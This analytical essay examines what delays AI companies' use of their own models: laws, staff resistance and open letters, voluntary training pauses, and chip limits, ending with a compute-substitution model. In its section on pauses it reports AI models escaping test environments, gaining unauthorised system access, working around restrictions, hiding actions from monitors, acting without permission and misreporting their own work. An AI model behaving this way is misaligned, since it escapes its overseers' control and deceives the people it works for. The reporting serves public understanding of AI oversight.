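Rules can also make companies less hesitant to use AI. The experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that uncertainty about the law holds firms back, so a developer might give its staff a new model sooner if it knew exactly which tests would satisfy the authorities. Stix and colleagues suggest a more direct benefit, offering companies access to energy and better security in return for telling the government about their internal systems.

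The state laws are already fairly consistent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three use the same core template. Levi and colleagues call them a patchwork because deadlines and audit duties differ, but in practice a company can prepare one framework and meet the shortest deadline everywhere. The laws also let developers meet some duties by following an approved federal standard, if one as strict as the state's own is created.

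AI companies, though, have little to gain from clear rules. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code while these laws were new or not yet in force, so legal uncertainty can't have held the company back much. Clear rules would help its customers in banking or medicine more, because they often don't know whether they may use a new system.

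## Resistance among people who build AI

The law mostly lets AI companies decide how to use AI internally, so their staff are better placed than regulators to slow its use. Davidson assumes they won't, because they understand AI and want to use it. Many of them have doubts about AI, but for different reasons. One engineer may distrust a coding agent because it makes mistakes. Another may fear that it will take her job or weaken her skills. A third may use the agent every day but want the whole industry to slow down because it works so well.

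### Programmers who use AI without trusting it

The 2025 edition of the annual developer survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, drew 49,009 responses. Of the respondents, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Over the same year, the share who distrusted the accuracy of AI output rose from 31% to 46%, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). News reports differ on the share who still trusted it. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* gives 33%, down from 43%, while TechSpot gives 29%, down from 40%.

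Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents choose to take part in this survey, so they may not represent developers in general. The answers also predate the AI agents of 2026 and don't separate out the views of AI company employees. But the survey does show that developers' use of AI tools can rise while their trust in them falls.

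Programmers can test code they doubt, but checking it sometimes takes more time than the AI saved. Most respondents said they spent more time than they expected fixing AI-written code. Avoiding a tool for this reason isn't cultural resistance, and it should become rarer as the tools improve. Distrust causes delay only if people keep avoiding a tool after it becomes good enough, perhaps because they last tried it a year ago. That mistake is less likely when the people who improved the tool are colleagues.

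### What Anthropic's engineers said about Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. It also interviewed 53 employees and studied its internal data on Claude Code. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Both figures were two to three times what they remembered from a year earlier. They used Claude most often to fix errors and to understand existing code. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to Claude.

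These answers warrant caution. The first item in Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, was the employee's name. Employees who tell their employer under their own names how useful its main product is may be tempted to exaggerate. Respondents also had to recall how much they had used AI 12 months earlier, and they chose from bands 20 percentage points wide.

Even so, some staff worried about losing technical skills or their jobs, and one described coming to work to put themselves out of a job (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). These fears evidently did not stop heavy use. An engineer who refuses to use Claude does little to protect her job, because her colleagues keep using it and she falls behind. Dockworkers could block automation because their union bargained for all of them at once, but few AI engineers have such a union. Many also own shares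 in their company, so they profit if automation succeeds.

### Companies that required staff to use AI

Several technology companies, including some that develop AI models, have pushed their technical staff to use AI, which suggests that some of them don't welcome it. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads work on large models at the Chinese company Xiaomi, said publicly that team members who had fewer than 100 conversations with AI a day could resign. The same article describes an internet company in Shenzhen that wants AI to write more than 80% of its programmers' code and marks them down if they fall short.

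Meta told employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would count in their performance reviews. Some then sent AI tools extra requests just to raise their count of tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. One employee built a leaderboard that awarded titles such as "Token Legend". In 2026 Meta told engineers it would not use token counts to measure their impact, according to Digital Trends' *Meta is changing how it judges employees after an unusual AI experiment*. A Meta spokesperson said the company had always judged people on their contributions.

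*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large medical-device company, shows how much a quota can distort figures on AI use. The company required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many people started using AI for the first time, but query counts clustered just at the target, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. When the company lowered the target to 100, queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. The number of useful queries hardly changed, and monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%.

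This company doesn't develop AI, but the lesson applies to any employer that rewards staff for how much they use AI. Reluctant staff can meet a quota without changing how they work, so the company appears to have adopted AI sooner than it has. *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that some employers have begun to reconsider for a different reason, the cost of all this use.

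Deliberate obstruction would be harder to detect. People Matters' *3 in 10 employees admit sabotaging AI adoption at work, report finds* describes a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, in which 29% of employees said they had obstructed their employer's adoption of AI. The survey covered employees in general, and Writer benefits if managers think they need help. Huxiu quotes a worker who leaves the AI's mistakes uncorrected for fear that it will learn the job. This could be a problem for an AI company that trains its next model on employees' corrections, though one person withholding them would matter little if hundreds of colleagues corrected the same mistakes.

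The online-shopping company Shopify offers a rough idea of how long reluctance lasts under pressure from management. In April 2025 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff he expected them to use AI by reflex. Teams that wanted to hire first had to show why AI couldn't do the work. By October 2026 he said he no longer had to enforce any of this, according to Search Engine Journal's *Shopify CEO*. If he is right, any resistance had stopped mattering within 18 months. But he is not a neutral witness, and he also said that an AI sceptic who keeps quiet will never be a top performer at such a company, which gives employees good reason to hide their doubts.

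### Open-source projects that refuse AI-written code

AI companies depend on software projects that outsiders maintain, often as volunteers, and some of these projects don't accept code written by AI. The council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, voted for a ban in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, adopted a similar policy in 2025. Its maintainers were concerned that contributors couldn't vouch for the legal origin of AI-generated code.

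Managers at an AI company can't overrule these maintainers, but they rarely need to, because open-source licences allow anyone to change their own copy of a program. If an agent at Anthropic repairs a fault in a program that its servers use, the company can install the repair the same day, even if the project rejects it. Engineers or agents then have to fit the private repair into every new version of the program. For a company with many such repairs, this work would be a steady nuisance, but it wouldn't cause a two-year delay.

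### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

Inside AI companies, objections to the pace of AI development are much more visible than refusals to use AI. On 28 July 2026, employees of several developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total soon passed 1,200.

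The letter warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing such research. It does not ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one.

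Leaders at AI companies signed the letter, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Boris Cherny, who leads the team behind Claude Code. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Most employees did not sign the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff counts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed. Those counts include people in sales and administration, and some employees may have agreed with the letter but preferred not to sign.

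The signatories also disagree about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. It also reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government steps in. Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". The signatories might not agree on when to use the option they asked for.

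### Resignations and warnings since the summer

One signatory, Jacob Coxon, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and said both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

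In early October, David Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he had left OpenAI, where he had helped draft the company's safety framework and overseen safety reports for 12 model launches. He argued that the company was rushing from one launch to the next and needed the kind of care found in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

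By late November the doubts had spread further. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to stop training new models, while others wanted to keep the best models inside the companies. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

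A halt to training, like a cap on computing power, would leave staff free to use the models they have. If companies instead kept their best models to themselves, customers would wait longer, while the companies' own researchers would get access as soon as before. Fear of releasing models could therefore widen the gap in access between the AI industry and everyone else. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

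### How much power do the objectors have?

Employees can change a company's decision if enough of them act together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google chose not to renew it. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days. In 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing some military uses of AI, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Each campaign concerned a single decision that managers could reverse. To keep a coding agent out of use, thousands of people would have to avoid using it every day while competitors used theirs.

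If all of the roughly 550 Anthropic employees who signed the July letter resigned at once, the company could replace that number in under three months at its recent rate of growth. It added about 4,400 people between the end of 2024 and September 2026, or a little over 200 a month. The damage would last longer, because the signatories include founders and leading researchers whose knowledge no recruit has. Automation could increase or reduce their influence. When one person directs the work of many agents, losing that person stops more work than it used to. If agents later need less direction, a walkout will matter less, so researchers who want to use their leverage may have to do it soon.

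Employees could have a more lasting effect through governments. In a September 2026 letter, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on developers to coordinate the pace of their work (New York State Assembly, 2026). After the warnings in November, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. If such pressure led to a binding limit on automated research, the delay could exceed two years. The limit would count as regulation, even though employees had helped bring it about.

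None of these quotas, letters or resignations involved staff at an AI company keeping a working tool out of use for more than a few months. That is weak evidence that it never happens, because a team that quietly avoids a tool leaves no public record and its employer doesn't want to publicize it. But a two-year delay across a whole company would be hard to reconcile with Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rising to 80% in 15 months. Staff are more likely to slow internal use when their managers share their fears, since managers can withdraw a model from everyone at once.

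## Pauses that AI companies have imposed on themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most advanced work in 2026 because they feared what their models might do, although no law required them to stop. Davidson's forecast of short lags leaves out long voluntary pauses.

Halting training only delays the next model, but withdrawing a working model from staff directly lengthens a company's adoption lag. The pauses in 2026 did some of both.

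### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the clearest case of a company withdrawing a model from its own staff. OpenAI had let some employees use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way round it, whereas earlier models gave up. OpenAI's tests had not caught this problem. The company withdrew the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can stop it. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published this account on 20 July, but didn't say how long its staff had gone without the model.

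The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July led to a larger stoppage. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first halted work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

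OpenAI's second reason for caution was that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. After reaching this conclusion on 7 August, OpenAI delayed Astra's release and parts of its development, and many tasks involving Astra had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place, but that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI began releasing Astra days later.

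Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own. For several weeks it also paused training in the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the sets of tasks and rewards used to train its models. By 31 August it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training. Outside testers had to agree to rules on isolation, monitoring and the limits they set for each model.

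Anthropic had already slowed itself down in the spring, with less publicity. Its engineers were producing training environments faster than the company could check them, and a flawed environment can teach a model to cheat. In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and kept each of those out until someone had fixed it. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer, so the reassignment probably lasted longer than any of the training pauses.

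On 20 September, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. During the pause, it used teams of agents to attack its own defences and repaired the flaws they found. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI's frontier models now train without live internet access.

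OpenAI also decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to offer to the public in October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who explained the decision to The Wall Street Journal. Jain said that, compared with its predecessor, the model was less honest about what it had done and would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. OpenAI hopes to train later versions from the same base model.

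| Company and date | What stopped | Reason | Length | What resumed, and on what terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments | Flaws that could teach models to cheat | About a month | Environments that had passed a new review |
| OpenAI, before 20 July | Internal use of a long-horizon model | Unwanted actions that tests had missed | Unpublished | Limited access, with monitoring of whole sessions |
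| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work, with stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest reinforcement-learning run | The same attack, and Astra's abilities | Under six weeks if the wait began on 20 July | The run itself, under new safety requirements |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Unauthorised access to real systems | Unpublished; over by 31 August | Evaluations by testers who accept new rules |
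| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | The same incidents | Several weeks for most | Most training, with real-time monitoring; some environments still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | A research model's limited internet access | 11 days | Training and internal use, with no live internet access in training |
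| OpenAI, from late September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and acting without permission | No end announced | The base model may serve for later versions |

None of the pauses with a known end lasted close to two years. Even OpenAI's largest run was delayed for at most about a twentieth of that time, if the delay began on 20 July, when the company traced the attack to its own agents. GPT-6.1 Astra has no release date, but a model that misleads its users arguably isn't useful. Altman described the decision as a normal part of business.

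Short pauses could still add up. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses together took up 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. If the company halted all frontier work for a third of the time, it would be two years behind schedule after about six years. This overstates the delay, because neither pause stopped all frontier work.

Some of the new safeguards slow the work without stopping it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it, so a fixed supply of chips supports about a sixth less AI work. Staff also wait longer for new models. Before more employees could use Astra, the model had to undergo a new compulsory test of whether it behaves as intended. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each move from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. OpenAI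 says its requirements slow releases, but it doesn't say how long the internal review takes. The length of that review may matter more for adoption inside the company than another 11-day pause.

### Will more capable models need longer checks?

As models take on longer tasks, thorough tests of them will tend to take longer, because a company can't learn in an afternoon how a model behaves when it works alone for a week. OpenAI's long-horizon model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but added up to something nobody would have approved, so testers had to look at the whole session. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, so testers need more evidence before they can trust a good result.

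Checks can also become a bottleneck without getting slower. If a company takes six months to develop a model and one month to check it, the check takes up a seventh of the total time. If AI cuts development to two months, the same check takes up a third. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, proposes that companies publish how long development and checking each take, which would show outsiders whether checking was keeping up. Anthropic's freeze in April happened because checking didn't keep up.

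AI can speed up the checks as well. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them, and the company fixed these flaws within 11 days. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. Part of the summer's delay also came from moving existing work to more secure computers, which the company won't have to repeat for every model. The September pause was shorter than the July one, even though it covered more of OpenAI's work.

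A short pause may also mean that the company didn't look hard enough for problems. METR and Redwood Research disclosed in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

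The length of future pauses probably depends most on what kind of fault causes them. Engineers can disconnect a cluster from the internet or repair software in days or weeks, but they have no dependable method for making a deceptive model honest. OpenAI plans to deal with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults through more training, which may work. But if several models in a row were deceptive and further training only taught them to hide the deception better, a careful company might have to wait years for a research breakthrough.

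### Anthropic's abandoned promise

Anthropic once promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In February 2026 it removed this commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its reasoning concerned the case where one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while others carry on. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

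This reasoning has some force, because if the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies. But the exception is very broad. Leading developers are often only months apart, so each can say that its lead is too small for it to pause. Competition would then rule out a long pause just when companies are most tempted to take risks.

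The change matters more for long pauses than for short ones. Anthropic stopped some of its training in the summer even though it had dropped the promise, presumably because it considered a delay of several weeks to part of its work less harmful than another incident. A pause of a year or more would set the company back much further, and its policy no longer commits it to one if its rivals are close behind.

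In August, OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, so each had reason to worry about releasing a model late. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

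One company's pause can also make it easier for another to pause. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic could hold back its next large models until about the end of the year, because its Opus 5.5 was then ahead. He would have let it resume sooner if OpenAI released a major upgrade or anyone else caught up. A mutual pause like this depends on every rival holding back, so it is unlikely to last two years.

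### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed solving this problem in three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Then the industry would coordinate how fast it advances, and finally governments would cooperate worldwide. He thought slowing down could gain "an extra year or two". Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

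The threshold for a serious delay is two years, far longer than any pause so far. Even a one-year delay would take about 33 stops as long as OpenAI's in September. If the companies instead agreed to advance at half their usual speed, they would have to do so for four years to cause a two-year delay. Even then, they would mostly be delaying new capabilities, not adoption.

Embedded evaluators would do little by themselves to slow a company. Their main use is to let competitors trust each other's commitments. A developer that agrees to hold back a training run needs to know that its rivals have done the same, and an outsider with access to the rivals' computers could confirm it. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI shows that outside evaluators can find faults the company has missed. It is less clear what evaluators could do if a company ignored them, and McKee argues that every developer should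 have to answer that question publicly.

Companies lose little by admitting evaluators, which helps to explain why two rivals agreed to it within days. Coordinating the pace is much harder, because each company would gain by continuing in secret while the others slowed down, and a developer outside the agreement could catch up openly. Competitors that agree to hold back their products also risk breaking competition law. Anthropic has called for a lawful, verifiable mechanism, and its leaders and many of its employees signed the July letter asking for government help with pacing.

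Amodei believes that competition can sometimes favour caution. He says in an essay, which Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that when recruits join because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the effect on recruitment is real, but objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race by taking part in it, and that its standards are still far too low. Amodei's method seems better suited to spreading practices that require little sacrifice than to persuading a rival to accept a year's delay.

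McKee questions the assumption that nobody can act alone. He examined fifty older mechanisms for holding organisations to account and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This supports the idea that one company could start by embedding evaluators or publishing checking times. It is weaker evidence that one company could give up a year's progress, because that, unlike publishing a number, could lose it customers to a rival.

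### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it may not be able to make its arguments as rigorous as those for an aircraft.

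*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜淑情, describes how OpenAI's safety rules for training runs would work. The training team explains how it has trained the model to behave and how it contains and monitors the model. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to an urgent alert during training, the run stops automatically. OpenAI was still introducing these rules when it published them.

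This could cause a delay of weeks or decades, depending on how much proof the reviewers demand. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. A strict reviewer would therefore have to refuse every such model until researchers found a way. But Westover thinks reviewers will tend to approve dangerous models, because the arguments will be confusing and the pressure to continue will be strong. He expects companies to carry on much as before.

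He also thinks that a rule which blocks only dangerous deployments may take effect too late. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this because they apply during training as well as before release. They don't address his point about pressure, because the people with a veto work for a company that loses money and market position when they use it. However, OpenAI also wants its internal oversight bodies to see the cases and auditors to have enough access to check them.

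Shared rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of a veto. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and says its own pauses hurt its competitive position. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass it. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

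Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's view that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human involvement, until it can be done safely. OpenAI says AI isn't improving itself this way today, so this position has not yet delayed anything. If AI became able to do it in 2028 and nobody could show that it was safe before 2031, a company that kept to this position would go three years without using a very profitable capability, and would have to watch throughout for competitors that had started.

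## Chips, electricity and construction

A shortage of chips can delay a developer's use of its own AI models, even after they have passed every safety check. If the developer has too few chips to run many agents, its staff must keep doing work that the agents could do. If it has enough to run the agents but too few to test the ideas they produce, it adopts them on time but gains less. Chip factories, data centres and power plants are slow to build, which limits how quickly developers can add computing capacity for either purpose.

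A shortage of chips for agents counts here as a physical bottleneck, although Davidson's model treats it as a lack of capability.

### How a developer divides its computing power

A developer uses its chips to train models for release, run experiments, run agents for its own staff and serve customers. Many of the chips can do more than one of these jobs, so these uses compete. In a 2025 interview, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that senior managers split the company's chips between research and products, and he described deciding who gets them as painful.

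The best public estimates of how AI companies use their computing power exclude what goes to serving customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development computing power for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. "Experiments" here means any training that did not directly produce a public model, from small tests to large runs that failed. Other researchers found similar ratios at Chinese companies.

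Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, relied on a press report with a very different estimate. It put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, which would make research a quarter of the total. The report may have counted many runs as training that Epoch AI counts as experiments. Outsiders can't tell how much computing power goes to testing ideas until a developer publishes a breakdown.

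Even less is known about agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of computing power that developers use to run models for their own research. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced a new family of models in July, reports only that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding agents and similar tools had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.1%, it had reached 10% by July. It can't grow 100-fold again if it is now above 1%.

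OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes a "compute-constrained world where model demand is growing faster than capacity", referring to the computers that serve customers. In February 2025 Sam Altman said that most paying subscribers had to wait for GPT-4.5 because of a shortage of chips. Neither case shows that OpenAI's own staff went without agents. While the company was testing GPT-5.6 internally, the average researcher who used it generated more than twice as much output a day as at the previous model's peak. Some of these researchers may have wanted more, but a tight limit on use would have prevented an increase of that size.

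A developer can also move chips from customers to its own researchers, as long as it can do without the revenue. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, or elevenfold in two years. If one developer's stock grows at that rate, a job that would take all of its agent chips today will take about a tenth of them in two years. A shortage could easily delay some internal uses by months, but a two-year delay is unlikely unless that growth stops.

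### What more AI researchers could achieve with the same chips

Economists often describe production with a formula in which one input can partly replace another. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = (aK^r + (1−a)L^r)^(1/r)

Y is how fast AI software improves, K is the compute used for experiments, and L is research labour by people or AI. The weight of compute is a, and r measures how easily labour can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−r), is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute.

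If today's K and L are both set at 1 and a is 0.5, Y is also 1. As AI supplies more labour, L grows while K stays fixed. If r is negative, L^r then shrinks towards zero, because raising a large number to a negative power gives a small one. The labour term shrinks with it, so Y approaches a^(1/r) × K, which it can never exceed.

With r = −0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2), or 4. Even an unlimited number of AI researchers would make software improve only four times as fast as today, because every further idea would have to wait for an experiment. With r = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, because researchers could make up for most missing experiments by choosing better ones, running smaller ones and stopping failures early. With r = −2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−0.5), or about 1.4, so the extra researchers would speed up software improvement by only about 40%. If r is zero or more, there is no ceiling.

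| r | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

The ceiling in the formula is proportional to K, so a company that doubles its experiment compute doubles the ceiling. But agents need chips too, and running them can take compute away from experiments. Suppose r is −2 and a company moves half of its experiment compute to running agents. Its research can then proceed at no more than 0.7 times its old speed, however many agents it runs. In that case managers would be right to ration agents. Outsiders might mistake this for resistance, but the rationing would not meet the test for a delay, because the extra use would not be profitable.

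The value of 0.5 for the weight a is also only a convenient choice. If companies spend their money efficiently, a equals the share of research spending that currently goes to compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute made up the rest, a would be about 0.67, and the ceiling would fall from 4 to about 2.3 for r = −0.5, and from 32 to about 8 for r = −0.2.

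### How far can researchers replace experiments?

Researchers at Epoch AI argued early in 2025 that a shortage of experiments could soon stop AI research from speeding itself up. They had no estimate of r for AI research, so they used one from American manufacturing. The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital there is about 0.7, which implies an r of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6.

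Davidson answered them in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. He wrote that estimates from the wider economy put r between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100. But those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands. Over longer periods, firms also find ways to make better use of the inputs they have plenty of, so estimates of r are closer to zero.

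His better arguments are specific to AI research. The economic estimates describe firms that hire more workers, not firms whose workers become cleverer or think faster. In a tiny survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one, and their median guess was six times. K is also not really fixed, because more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power to train, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.

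One objection is that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, so they grow as the models do. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips for a decade, so the world can run fewer such experiments than before, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against a hard limit but weaker evidence against a mild one, because companies also hired many more researchers over that decade, which may have partly made up for running fewer experiments.

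Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. He can't believe that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, given how many ways they would have to save computing power. This is a judgement, though he discussed it with people who do this research. He concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value would matter little until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The table above suggests it would matter sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, research goes 32 times as fast if r is 0 but only ten times as fast if r is −0.2. He sees a 10% to 40% chance of software progress alone giving AI the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

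Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to measure the elasticity in AI companies, using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by raising compute per employee more than in proportion, compute and labor are substitutes. On this reading, the elasticity is 2.58, which corresponds to r of about 0.6 and no ceiling.

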